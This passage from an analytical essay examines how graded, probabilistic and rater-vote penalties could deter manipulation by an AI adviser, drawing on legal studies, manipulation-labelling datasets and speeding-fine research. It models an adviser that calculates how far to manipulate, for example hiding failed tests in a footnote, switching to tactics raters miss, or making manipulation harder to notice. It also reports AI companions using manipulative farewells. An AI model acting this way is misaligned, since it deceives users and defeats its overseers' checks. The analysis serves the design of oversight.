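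Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, ask how uncertainty affects the people subject to a rule, not society as a whole. Under graduated sanctions, which rise with the size of the violation, more doubt about the line always makes these people worse off. The same is true when enforcers pursue the worst violations more often. For example, if a graduated penalty is 10 points per unit above a line at 0.5, an adviser at 0.5 loses nothing. If the line is instead equally likely to be at 0.3 or 0.7, the adviser loses 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. The average rises because being below the line earns no credit to offset the penalty for being above it.

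Uncertainty about the size of the fine or the chance of detection does not in itself burden an actor who cares only about averages, but an unclear scale does. Baker and Raskolnikov suggest that this burden helps explain why three quarters of the 2,580 businesses in one survey would have accepted higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning. They also find that uncertainty can help a firm that must seek approval in advance. If the regulator approves only proposals that clearly exceed what the law demands, an uncertain law gives the firm some chance that the regulator will demand very little.

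### What the calculations take for granted

All the figures for the adviser assume that it knows *F*. An optimizer that sends thousands of messages and observes the penalties can learn the curve quite well for the kinds of message it has tried. People usually have to guess, and Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci point out that they reasonably use themselves as evidence of what is normal. This can help, since people who find it easy to take care will expect the law to demand more care. But under a rule against "abnormally dangerous" activities, people used to danger would underestimate their chance of punishment. A marketing team that sees countdown timers everywhere may likewise overestimate how many outsiders would accept one.

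The calculations also assume risk neutrality, under which a 1 percent chance of losing 100 points is no worse than a certain loss of 1. Calfee and Craswell show that when a liable party pays for the full harm, risk aversion strengthens the tendency to overcomply. A cautious adviser facing a fine of 6 would thus stay below 0.31. It would also suffer more from the fine of 150, and might strip its reports of every emphasis that any rater could dislike, including emphasis that helps the engineer. Fines deter less when the actor has little to lose, because nobody can collect more than that. If the actor has only 20 points to lose, the best the developer can do with this lottery is 0.19.

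The least realistic assumption may be that manipulation varies along a single dimension, so that the objection share depends only on how manipulative a message is. Raters also find some tactics easier to notice than others. Suppose the adviser can use flattery instead of selective emphasis, with the same gain at each degree, but the raters' curve for flattery is centred on 0.7. With a fine of 6, its best choice is flattery to degree 0.48, which has an expected score of 3.05, compared with 1.84 for selective emphasis at 0.31. The developer could raise the fine for flattery, but only after discovering that the raters had been missing it.

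## What disagreement among raters measures

When one randomly drawn rater decides whether to penalize the adviser, the expected penalty depends on the share of raters who object, which a developer can estimate by counting votes. But people may object to a message, or fail to object, for reasons that have little to do with how manipulative it is.

### From a vague word to a count of votes

The idea of counting speakers predates fuzzy logic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mathematician Émile Borel observed in 1907 that people can apply vague words differently. He thought it was a mistake to demand a yes-or-no answer about whether something is a heap.

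In 1937 the philosopher Max Black proposed a way to measure this variation. He imagined a museum with a long row of exhibits, each barely different from its neighbour, running from a Chippendale chair to a shapeless lump of wood. For each exhibit, he would ask many people whether it is a chair and divide the number who say yes by the number who say no. As more people answer, this ratio approaches a limit, which Black called the consistency with which people apply the word. Plotting this limit along the row gives the word's consistency profile, which falls steeply for a precise word and gently for a vague one. If 30 of 100 people call message 30 manipulative, Black's ratio is 30/70, or about 0.43, which carries the same information as an objection share of 0.3.

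Some later fuzzy logicians interpreted degrees of membership as the results of such votes. On this reading, a message is manipulative to degree 0.3 if 30 percent of competent speakers would call it manipulative when forced to choose. This gives Keefe's question about her coat an answer of sorts, since the share of voters who would call it red determines whether it is red to degree 0.322 or 0.321.

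Counting raters also removes the need to choose a rule for how "and" combines degrees, since the developer can ask how many raters find a message both deceptive and pressuring. The raters play the role that admissible boundaries play in supervaluationism.

Converting a share of votes into a position on a scale requires assuming that each rater has a cut-off. Rater *i* objects to a message of degree *x* if *x* is above that rater's cut-off *c*ᵢ, so the objection share *F*(*x*) is the fraction of cut-offs below *x*. If five raters have cut-offs of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a message of degree 0.55 is above three of them and has an objection share of 0.6.

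The share of raters who call a message manipulative measures how many raters' cut-offs the message has passed, but not by how much. If 80 of 100 raters have cut-offs between 0.45 and 0.55, the share rises by 80 percentage points as the message's degree of manipulativeness, *x*, goes from 0.45 to 0.55. The share equals *x* everywhere only if the cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts the voting reading can reply that the share is the degree and that no deeper scale exists, but then replacing the raters changes how manipulative the message is.

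Having the same people rate several messages can test the assumption that they share one scale and differ only in their cut-offs. Suppose 30 raters object to selective emphasis and 60 to false urgency. If the assumption holds, all 30 must be among the 60. If a dozen of those 30 do not object to the false urgency, the raters are either inconsistent or using more than one scale, perhaps because some mind omissions most and others mind pressure.

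### What happened when people labelled manipulation

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *MentalManip*, an early dataset of this kind, from film scripts. They used key phrases and a classifier to find dialogues likely to contain manipulation. Three students from a group of 17 then labelled each dialogue by answering yes or no to whether it contained elements of mental manipulation.

The researchers released one version of the data with only the dialogues on which raters were unanimous, and another with all 4,000 dialogues, each labeled with the majority's answer. Comparing the two shows which dialogues the raters disagreed on.

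| Students who saw manipulation | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2,016 |
| 2 of 3 | 802 |
| 1 of 3 | 283 |
| 0 of 3 | 899 |

Two randomly chosen students who rated the same dialogue always agree if the vote was unanimous and agree one time in three if it was split. Across all the dialogues, they agree 82 percent of the time. But about 66 percent of all the votes were yes, so people answering at random in that proportion would agree 55 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the most they could have achieved above chance. Here that is (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.6, and Wang and colleagues report 0.596.

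Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, studied conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user, both played by language models. Seven annotators, who had all scored full marks on a test of English comprehension and the definitions of manipulative tactics, rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the chatbot was being manipulative. They found manipulation in 84 percent of conversations where the prompt requested a manipulative tactic, 75 percent where it requested only persuasion, and 10 percent where it requested helpfulness. Either the models often used manipulation when asked to persuade, or the annotators' cut-offs were low enough to count a good deal of ordinary persuasion as manipulation.

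Three annotators rated each of 100 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.61 for manipulation in general but only 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging (undermining someone's confidence). People evidently agree more on whether a chatbot is manipulating someone than on how. This supports basing a penalty on one overall judgment from raters instead of separate scores for each tactic.

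Such statistics also depend on how common the tactic is. Suppose two raters each report negging in 10 percent of conversations and agree in 85 percent of cases. The formula for kappa puts the agreement expected by chance at 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.17. Gwet's AC1, an alternative, puts chance agreement at 18 percent for the same data and comes to 0.82. Contro and colleagues report an alpha of 0.24 and an AC1 of 0.76 for emotional blackmail. Neither figure alone measures how vague the term "emotional blackmail" is.

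In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of conversations among several people, five students labelled each dialogue and reached a kappa of 0.429. The students found manipulation by anger or shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. These are hard to judge without knowing whether the accusation is fair or the innocence is real, so part of the disagreement may come from missing facts.

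Agreement can be much higher when raters have fixed categories or full information. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 replies that six companion apps gave when a user said goodbye. Two of the researchers defined six categories of manipulative reply, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon, and then coded the replies. Alpha was at least 0.91 for every app. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), which covers the manipulation of information in conversations, two graduate students who could see all the evidence labelled 100 samples with a kappa of 0.782.

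Raters also differ when asked how much manipulation a dialogue contains. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 14 annotators scored 1,680 dialogues between a language model and a simulated user. Two annotators scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, so each annotator's total could reach 150. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, and even people scoring the same dialogues used the scale differently. The researchers therefore rescaled each annotator's scores to have the same average and spread before comparing them with an AI judge's scores.

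| Study | Raters per item | What they answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | Manipulative, yes or no | kappa 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | 5 | Manipulative, yes or no | kappa 0.429 |
| Contro and colleagues | 3 | Seven-point agreement | alpha 0.61 |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 2 | Six fixed categories or none | alpha 0.91 or more |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | 2 | Labels, with full evidence | kappa 0.782 |

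The studies used different materials, and each team decided how many doubtful cases to include, so these numbers can't be used to rank the studies by how vague their subjects are.

### Why thirty people out of a hundred might object

Suppose 30 of 100 raters object to the adviser's message that puts the failed tests in a footnote. This split could have several causes, which the developer could tell apart by investigating.

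- Noise. Every rater might be the sort of person who objects three times in ten, depending on mood and attention. A second round would again produce about 30 objections, but only about nine people would object both times.
- Differing standards. The same 30 people object each time, and they also object more often than the others to other messages.
- Group differences. Perhaps 25 of the 40 engineers on the panel object, but only 5 of the 60 other raters.
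- Unclear instructions. Thirty raters think that an unintentional omission counts as manipulation and 70 think that it doesn't. Once the developer says which is meant, most of the disagreement disappears.
- Missing facts. Some raters assume that the full test results were attached and others assume that they weren't.

The labelling studies provide some evidence of most of these. Wang and colleagues say that some of their annotators set higher thresholds for manipulation than others, as the cut-off model requires. But the annotators also reported that long sessions made them oversensitive, until they saw manipulation everywhere. A dialogue labelled late in the day could therefore get more objections than the same dialogue labelled in the morning, because the annotators' cut-offs had fallen.

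A small panel can establish little about groups of raters. In their study, average agreement was 0.82 between women, 0.83 between women and men, and 0.91 between men, but only 3 of the 17 annotators were men.

Instructions can shift all raters' cut-offs at once. Yue and colleagues told their AI judge to count even one extra sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model's private reasoning shows that it planned the sentence as a tactic. They also warned the judge not to give zeros lightly. A judge with those instructions will give scores above zero to many messages that an ordinary reader would find friendly.

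To separate these causes, a developer needs many raters per message and the same raters on many messages. Two or three ratings per dialogue are too few. The DICES dataset, which Google researchers released in 2023, comes much closer to meeting these requirements. In one part, more than a hundred people in the United States, recruited to balance gender, age and ethnicity, all judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. With data like this, a developer can check whether the same people are consistently strict and whether those who object to a conversation come mostly from one group. Noise is harder to isolate unless people rate some conversations twice. DICES covers safety in general, so it is more useful as a design for studying manipulation than as a measurement of it.

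Only some of this disagreement reflects vagueness. If disagreement about the footnote persists when attentive raters know all the facts and have the same instructions, the footnote may be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an absolute borderline case. But the disagreement could also be moral. Engineers who object may agree with everyone else about how far the footnote obscures the failures, but think that engineers owe each other more candour.

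High agreement among raters doesn't show that a word like "manipulative" is precise. Giving raters fixed categories may raise agreement, just as stipulating a cutoff may. Two coders can consistently apply the category "makes the user feel they are leaving too soon" without settling whether every mild reply in it is manipulative. Raters who are all unsure may also give the same answer when the form offers only yes and no.

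### How a panel creates a cliff

The developer still has to turn the votes into a penalty. In the calculations with a fine of 6, the adviser did best at a degree of 0.31, where 13 percent of raters would object. If the developer draws nine raters instead of one, the chance that none objects is 0.87⁹, or 29 percent, and the chance that at least five object is about 0.3 percent. A rule that requires a majority vote would therefore almost never penalize this message, although about one rater in eight finds it manipulative.

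| Share of people who would object | Chance of a penalty with one rater | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 0.3% | about 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | about 0 |
| 45% | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| 55% | 55% | 62% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | about 100% |

When a majority vote decides whether to penalize a message, enlarging the panel makes the chance of a penalty rise more sharply around 50 percent support. Suppose 45 percent of raters would call one message manipulative and 55 percent would say the same of another. Their chances of a penalty differ by 10 percentage points when one rater decides, but by 69 points when 101 raters vote. The developer may have enlarged the panel to make its decisions more accurate, but they become more accurate only about which side of 50 percent a message is on.

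With the same gains and fine of 6, the adviser's best choice rises from 0.31 with one rater to about 0.38 with a majority vote of nine raters and 0.45 with a majority vote of 101. As the number of raters grows, it moves back toward 0.5, its best choice under the threshold prohibition.

Other voting rules change the point at which the chance of a penalty rises sharply. If one objection from a panel of nine is enough, the message that 13 percent of raters object to is penalized 71 percent of the time, and a large enough panel would penalize almost any message. If the rule requires unanimity, a large panel would penalize only the most blatant lies.

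Researchers who prepare training data make the same choice when they reduce several votes to one label. In the film dialogues, the majority rule gives the same label to the 802 dialogues with two votes out of three and the 2,016 with all three. The unanimous version leaves out all 1,085 split dialogues. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogue, likewise tried to keep only the cases on which most of its four annotators agreed. That may be sensible for a dataset meant to contain clear examples, but a detector trained on such data has had few examples of the borderline cases that a graded penalty is supposed to handle.

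### Keeping the slope

A penalty proportional to the share of raters who object avoids the sudden jump that a threshold creates. Suppose a message loses 100 × *k*/*n* points when *k* of *n* raters object. If each rater drawn has a 13 percent chance of objecting, each adds 13/*n* points on average, so the expected penalty is 13 points regardless of the number of raters.

Adding raters makes the adviser's loss depend less on luck but doesn't change the average loss. With one rater, the adviser loses either nothing or 100 points. With nine, it loses nothing 29 percent of the time, 11 points 38 percent of the time, and 22 or more the remaining third of the time. The standard deviation falls from 34 points to 11. Very large fines also become less alarming. With one rater and the 150-point fine needed to make the plain report the best choice, about one plain report in 150 lost all 150 points. With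 nine raters and a proportional penalty, about 6 in 100 would lose something, usually around 17 points, and the average loss would still be 1 point.

The expected penalty stays the same only because the penalty is a straight line. Suppose the developer wants to be gentle with low shares and sets the penalty at 100 times the square of the share. If everyone voted, the message at 13 percent would lose 100 × 0.13², or 1.7 points. But if one rater votes, the observed share is either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither, so the expected penalty is still 13 points. In general, with *p* for the true share, it is

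100 × [*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

The second term comes from chance variation in the panel, so the penalty depends on the panel's size. With nine raters the formula gives 2.9 points. A developer who cuts the panel to three to save money also raises the penalty for mild manipulation to 5.5 points. With a curve that bends the other way, such as 100 times the square root of the share, small panels are too lenient. One rater again gives 13 points, whereas the whole population would give 36.

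The developer can correct for this in some cases. To make the expected penalty proportional to the square of *p*, the true share of raters who object, the developer can draw two raters independently and impose 100 points only if both object, which happens with probability *p*². A cube requires three raters who all object. No panel of fixed size can reproduce a perfectly sharp threshold in *p*, because under every voting rule the chance of a penalty changes smoothly with *p*.

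### Tactics that few people notice

When only a small share of raters object to a message, the technique may be subtle. Suppose only 20 percent of raters notice that the adviser has moved the failures to a footnote, but 65 percent of those who notice object. Then 13 percent of all raters object, the same share as for a mildly flattering opening that everyone notices and few mind. Both messages get the same penalty, and an adviser trained with that penalty gains by making its manipulation harder to notice, or even by misleading the raters themselves.

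De Freitas and colleagues found a tactic that had a large effect and caused little resentment. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those whose companion replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," sent 3.6. Those whose companion described grabbing their arm and refused to let them go sent 1.6.

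A separate group of 1,137 people each read and rated one of these exchanges. The grabbing made them more inclined to abandon the app, complain about it and hold the company responsible. The teasing hint had no detectable effect on any of these, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A penalty based on complaints would thus have fallen on the less effective tactic and missed the hint, which people identified as manipulative when asked directly.

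One reply is to use expert raters who know what to look for, or to show ordinary raters what an expert would have found. The developer could give ordinary raters the test log, point out the footnote and then ask whether they object. In the example, the share who object would rise from 13 to 65 percent if the people who missed the footnote reacted like those who noticed it. The high agreement in *What People Choose Not to Say* fits this proposal, but its raters saw the full evidence throughout, so the paper doesn't show how much the evidence helped. Experts who agree may also share a mistake. For example, people trained to find manipulation might object to an emphasis that helps most readers.

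### Whose cut-offs count

The objection share also depends on whom the developer recruits. On the panel where 25 of 40 engineers and 5 of 60 other people objected, the share was 30 percent. If engineers had made up only 10 percent of that panel, the share would have been about 14 percent, and the penalty for the same message would have been less than half as large. The panels in the labelling studies were mostly students, graduates or the researchers themselves, and Wang and colleagues preferred applicants who had studied psychology or linguistics.

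Random sampling from a stated population solves part of this problem, because the share among raters then estimates the share in that population, but someone must still choose the population. For a message to an engineer about payment software, a panel of engineers seems right, since they know what she would want to be told, but they may also be less bothered by tactics that are common in their trade. A developer can report the share for each group and disclose how it weights the groups, as a dataset like DICES would allow, but choosing the weights means deciding whose standards should govern the adviser.

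### Severity and confidence

The share of raters who object to a message doesn't measure how strongly they object. Nearly everyone would object to the lie about the grey icon, even though it is trivial, while only a few raters might object to some other message, and those few might consider it a disgrace.

The developer could also ask for a severity score, but these scores have problems too. Yue and colleagues had to rescale theirs, so a score of 0 means average for that annotator rather than not manipulative. Such scores work for comparing models, but not for setting a penalty that should be zero for a plain report. In the companion study, readers rated the company's liability at 58 out of 100 even after a neutral goodbye. They also answered two questions meant to measure legal responsibility so differently that the researchers analysed them separately. After the grabbing message, they rated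 the company's liability at 76 but whether it deserved to be sued at only 37. Severity evidently covers several questions, so the designer has to choose which one to ask.

An even split among 100 raters could mean that 50 are certain and 50 are equally certain of the opposite, or that all 100 are guessing. Wang and colleagues asked each annotator to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Annotators with higher average confidence did not agree more with the others (the correlation was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 17 people). Some habitually chose 4 or 5, and others rarely did. Weighting votes by stated confidence would therefore give more influence to people who habitually report high confidence, with little reason to think they are better judges.

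### Predicting the votes

Nobody can put every message an AI system sends before a hundred people. A developer can instead train a model to predict how people would vote. If a fraction *p* of raters would object and the model predicts *q*, a standard way to score it is the average loss

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The model therefore learns the share from individual votes, even if each message has only one, provided it sees enough similar messages. Training on majority labels teaches it something else. With three raters and a true share of 13 percent, the majority objects only 4.6 percent of the time, and that is the number the model would learn to predict. So a developer who wants a graded penalty should keep the individual votes.

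It is still uncertain how well such predictions work for manipulation. After rescaling, the total scores from Yue and colleagues' AI judge had a correlation of 0.459 with the human scores. The researchers take this as support for the judge, but it means that one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Contro and colleagues found that a small model trained on their data detected manipulation about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did without such training, and that neither was reliable enough for real oversight. A model used to set penalties should pass a stricter test, in which fresh raters object to about 13 in 100 of the messages for which it predicts a share of 13 percent. Its predictions should be equally accurate for kinds of messages that the adviser invented after the model was trained.

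## How people respond to stepped, sliding and uncertain penalties

In the calculations, the adviser found the most profitable degree of manipulation to two decimal places. People rarely know the chance of a penalty, may misremember its size and can't control their conduct that precisely. Speeding is a good test of how much these limits matter, because speed has an undisputed scale, cameras record it, and countries penalize it in different ways.

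### Germany's stepped fines

German speeding fines rise in steps. After a reform in February 2009, a driver going 20 km/h over the limit on the Autobahn owed 30 euros, while a driver going 21 km/h over owed 93.50 euros and received a penalty point. Within each step, driving faster did not increase the penalty. Economists call each jump a notch. The schedule resembles a series of threshold prohibitions.

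In *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017) asked whether drivers crowd just below the notches. In their model, a driver gains *v*(*x*) from travelling at speed *x* and has a chance *p* of passing a camera and paying *f*(*x*), so the driver's expected score is *v*(*x*) − *p* × *f*(*x*). The fine is flat between notches, so a driver does best either at the speed they would choose without any fines or exactly at a notch. The notch is better if the jump in the fine, multiplied by *p*, outweighs the value the driver places on the lost speed. If everyone followed the model, cars would bunch just below each notch and leave a gap just above it, much as the adviser settled at exactly 0.5 under the threshold prohibition.

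Drivers can respond to notches only if they know about them. In an online survey of about 1,000 Germans in June 2013, respondents guessed the fines for randomly chosen speeds, and most of the actual notches appeared as increases in the median guess. When the researchers asked directly where the penalty increases, about half the respondents placed any given notch correctly. They were less accurate about the amounts, and their guesses were closer to the old fines, which the reform had replaced more than four years earlier. Nearly three quarters admitted to speeding, and 85 percent of those said they would keep just below a notch.

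To compare these answers with what drivers do, Traxler and colleagues used 154,970 tickets from mobile cameras, which had measured roughly six million cars on stretches of Autobahn with a limit of 100 km/h. Because police mostly ignored small violations, the researchers added about 290,000 readings from single-lane roads, where roadside sensors record every car and never lead to a fine. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of cars at each speed and measured how far the number in the range just below each notch exceeded the curve. The table gives this excess as a percentage of the average that the curve predicts for that range.

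| Notch, in km/h over the limit | Source | Excess just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sensors | 5%, not clearly different from zero |
| 15 | Sensors | 17% |
| 20 | Tickets | Positive but imprecise |
| 25 | Tickets | 36% |
| 30 | Tickets | 42% |
| 40, 50 and 60 | Tickets | None |

The sensors showed no bunching at the speed limit itself. Neither source showed gaps above the notches, though under the model no attentive driver would choose those speeds.

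Traxler and colleagues suggest several reasons why the bunching is so modest. European rules let a speedometer overstate a car's speed by up to 13 percent, so a driver who reads 130 km/h may be going 115. Police also round the measured speed down, subtract 3 percent and round down again, which turns 140.6 km/h into 135. Most respondents knew of this tolerance, but only 36 percent of those who did could state the rule. Drivers who aim for a notch will therefore often miss it. Others probably don't expect a camera, which makes *p* close to zero and every notch irrelevant. At 50 km/h over the limit, a driver also risks a driving ban, so another 80 euros may matter little.

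Drivers still responded to the reform despite controlling their speed imprecisely. The reform raised the jump in the fine at 20 km/h over the limit from 33.50 to 63.50 euros and increased all the fines above it. The share of cars going more than 20 km/h over fell from 3.0 to 2.3 percent. Tickets just below 20 km/h over became more common, while the excess of tickets below the next jump, at 25 km/h over, fell from 39 to 26 percent. Other changes may have contributed to these before-and-after differences, but they fit the prediction that increasing one jump leads drivers near higher jumps to slow down.

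A marketing team that wanted to stop just short of a line against manipulation would find it even harder to aim, since it has no gauge for measuring pressure or deception. Its conduct would probably bunch less sharply than the adviser's. But a lack of bunching does not show that a threshold works well, because people who aim badly may land on either side of it, and people who stay well below it have no reason to improve.

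### What a smooth schedule would gain and lose

If the harm from speeding rises steadily with speed, the penalty arguably should too. In the Netherlands, the fine rises with each additional km/h. The argument for stepped penalties is that people can remember them. Economists call a rule salient if people notice it and take it into account. A smooth schedule may be less salient because it gives drivers no particular number to watch for.

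Traxler and colleagues estimate how much salience a smooth schedule could lose before the loss outweighed the gain. They consider drivers measured at 128 km/h or more and assume that only those who bunch at a notch take the fines into account. By that assumption, 34 percent are attentive and the other 66 percent drive as if there were no cameras. If a charge that rises smoothly at about the same average rate replaces the steps, each attentive driver in the model slows to 22 km/h below the speed they would choose without fines.

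- A driver who would choose 129 km/h was already just below a notch, so the steps had no effect. Under the smooth schedule, this driver slows to 107.
- A driver who would choose 154 km/h had slowed to 129 to stay below the same notch. Under the smooth schedule, this driver speeds up a little, to 132.

In the model's units, the smooth schedule produces an average gain of 84.66 for each driver who stays attentive and an average loss of 157.34 for each driver who stops paying attention and returns to his or her preferred speed. The schedule is therefore better overall if no more than about 35 percent of the attentive drivers stop paying attention (84.66 / (84.66 + 157.34) = 0.35), which is 12 percent of all the drivers considered.

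Traxler and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its assumption that only bunching drivers are attentive is strong. If everyone had been attentive under the steps, the limit would be 35 percent of all drivers instead of 12. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that notches reduce accidents, since drivers who bunch travel at more similar speeds. It doesn't show how many drivers would actually stop paying attention. The Dutch fine would allow a direct comparison, but Traxler and colleagues left that to future research.

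For penalties on manipulation, the loss of salience could well be larger. The German notches are round numbers that appear on a dashboard, but a copywriter has no display showing that a draft has reached degree 0.37. "Never invent a deadline" is easier to remember than any penalty curve. A regulator could compromise by publishing a few grades with an example of each, though this would bring back small jumps between them.

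### A cut-off that nobody announced

An authority can keep a line secret instead of making it easy to remember. The police in Říčany, a town just outside Prague, did this when the town installed speed cameras on five commuter roads in 2014. They ticketed only cars going at least 14 km/h over the limit and never disclosed this cut-off. But anyone could look up the higher threshold, 23 km/h over the limit, at which the fine rose from about $40 to about $85.

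In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) followed more than a million cars for four years. Speed cameras recorded all 26 million trips, including lawful ones, which let them compare how people drove before and after a ticket. They also compared cars whose highest speed over several months was just above the secret cut-off for tickets with cars whose highest speed was just below it. The two groups were otherwise alike, but only the first usually got a ticket.

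A ticket reduced the share of trips above the speed limit by about a third, from 30 to 20 percent, and the share fast enough for another ticket by 70 percent. Average speed fell by about 3 percent. The effect began as soon as the ticket arrived and lasted at least two years among cars that regularly drove through the camera zone. Ticketed cars also slowed down in other camera zones.

Dušek and Traxler distinguish two ways of learning from a ticket. In fine-grained updating, a driver ticketed for going 16 km/h over the limit concludes that 16 is too much, tries 15 and then 13, and eventually settles just below the cut-off for tickets. In coarse updating, the driver concludes that the cameras punish speeding in general and slows to the limit. The evidence favours coarse updating for most drivers. Trips at 7 to 14 km/h over the limit, which never led to a ticket, fell by about half, as did trips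 at 14 to 21 km/h over. Most of the missing trips reappeared slightly below the legal limit. Even local cars that frequently passed the cameras did not start to bunch below the cut-off.

Dušek and Traxler conclude that keeping a cut-off ambiguous can strengthen deterrence. They suggest the same may be true of petty theft, minor tax evasion and other offences that authorities tolerate up to some unstated point. However, drivers did not bunch below the public notch at 23 km/h over the limit either. The cameras measured average speed over several hundred metres, which makes any exact target hard to hit. The lack of bunching therefore can't show that secrecy made the difference. Testing that would require a comparison with a similar town that had published its cut-off.

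Říčany also had a clear public rule as well as a hidden one. A driver who got a ticket could slow to the posted limit of 50 km/h. A person penalized for manipulation under a vague rule has no such limit to return to, and coarse updating could lead a cautious writer to give up useful emphasis along with slanted emphasis. To copy Říčany, a rule-maker would have to publish a strict, simple rule, such as "report every failed test in the first paragraph", and secretly tolerate small departures from it.

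Some drivers responded less to their first ticket. In the sample that Dušek and Traxler used to study the timing of the response, about 17.5 percent of the cars with one ticket went on to get a second. The speeding rate of these cars fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in the ten weeks after the first ticket, compared with about 10 for the others. Their drivers seem to have adjusted in small steps, though people who later reoffended would naturally have slowed less. Cars also tended to go faster and faster before their first ticket, as if their drivers were testing what they could get away with, and a secret threshold is least useful against people who keep doing that.

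The amount of the fine mattered much less than getting one. Dušek and Traxler found no clear difference, on average, between drivers who received the higher fine and those who received the lower one. In light traffic, where speeding is easiest, the higher fine seems to have reduced average speed by another 1.5 km/h, but the evidence for this is weak. In a later paper, they found no robust difference in speeding between drivers whose tickets came quickly and those whose tickets came late. If this applies more widely, a penalty that is delayed by waiting for a panel of raters need not lose its effect.

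### Doubt about the penalty and doubt about the rule

Drivers in Říčany knew the speed limit, so they could be unsure only about enforcement. Under a vague rule, people can also be unsure whether they have broken it. Experiments suggest that these two kinds of uncertainty have different effects.

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, gave participants real money and offered them an action that paid more but might lead to a fine. They varied what participants knew about the fine while keeping its average size and average probability the same. For instance, some participants were told that the chance of a fine was 30 percent, others that it was either 20 or 40 percent with equal odds, and others only that it was either 20 or 40 percent. They varied knowledge of the fine's size in the same way. In general, the less participants knew, the less often they took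 the action.

Someone who multiplies probabilities would treat the first two conditions alike, since a chance that is equally likely to be 20 or 40 percent averages 30 percent. Earlier research gave some reason to expect the opposite result, because people often prefer to gamble on a large loss rather than accept a small certain one. One of the three researchers had predicted that uncertain fines would deter less. Baker and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary.

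Their result is relevant to how much a rule-maker should reveal about a panel of raters. If people know that 30 percent of raters would object to a message, they are in the first condition. If they know only that the share might be 20 or 40 percent, their situation is closer to the third condition, and they may be more cautious. The experiment does not show whether a 30 percent chance of losing 100 points deters people more than a certain loss of 30 points.

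Even if a lottery deters well, people may think it unfair. Baker and colleagues recall a New York judge who tossed a coin in 1982 to decide whether a man should spend twenty or thirty days in jail. The public was outraged, and the judge was formally censured. People seem to object less when chance determines who gets caught, as it does when police investigate a random half of reported crimes. Letting one randomly drawn rater decide a penalty looks more like the coin toss, because two people whose identical messages were both examined could receive different penalties. Using a larger panel and setting the penalty in proportion to the share of raters who object would reduce such differences.

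Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, examined how uncertainty about the rule itself affects compliance. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States read versions of a hypothetical scenario that had the same expected sanction but different sources of uncertainty. They were less inclined to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but imperfectly enforced. Because this was a survey, without the real payments of the earlier experiment, it is weaker evidence of what people would do.

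The two findings are compatible because participants in the first experiment could doubt how likely or large a fine would be, while some in the second could also doubt that they were doing anything wrong. People can interpret a vague rule in their own favour. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a paper on how ordinary people judge culpability, cites later work by Feldman and Teichman in which people set their own standards of what was reasonable, partly according to how much uncertainty there was.

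This is a problem for probabilistic penalties that rely on disagreement among raters. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of being fined for a countdown timer. If that is because inspectors check three sites in ten and fine every one they find using such a timer, the company's managers know they are breaking a rule. If it is because three raters in ten object to the timer, the managers can tell themselves that most people find it acceptable. The expected fine is the same, but Feldman and Teichman's results suggest that managers would comply less in the second case.

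Some evidence suggests people respond more to the chance of a penalty than to its size. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) ran a laboratory game in which participants could take something from another player, and a third person decided, on imperfect evidence, whether to punish them. The expected probability of punishment strongly influenced whether participants took, but the size of the sanction did not. Together with the weak effect of higher fines in Říčany, this is a reason to prefer probabilistic penalties for people, because a schedule that raises the probability with the degree of manipulation changes the quantity they seem to notice.

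The people who decided on punishment paid attention to the quality of the evidence, but neither the harm nor the size of the sanction affected how often they punished. The calculations for the adviser's lottery assumed that the same share of raters would object as the fine rose from 2 to 150 points, although larger fines might make raters more reluctant. The game offers some support for this assumption, but its participants judged whether someone had taken something, which is a clearer question than whether a message is manipulative.

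### When a fine makes conduct worse

Penalties can also change what people think about the conduct. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where some parents regularly collected their children late. After several weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose, settled at roughly twice its earlier level, and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine some weeks later.

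One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now regarded the extra time as something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not depend on guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. In Říčany, by contrast, drivers who got a ticket learned that the cameras had consequences. Both explanations can account for why lateness did not fall when the fine ended, since parents would not forget what they had learned or immediately feel guilty again.

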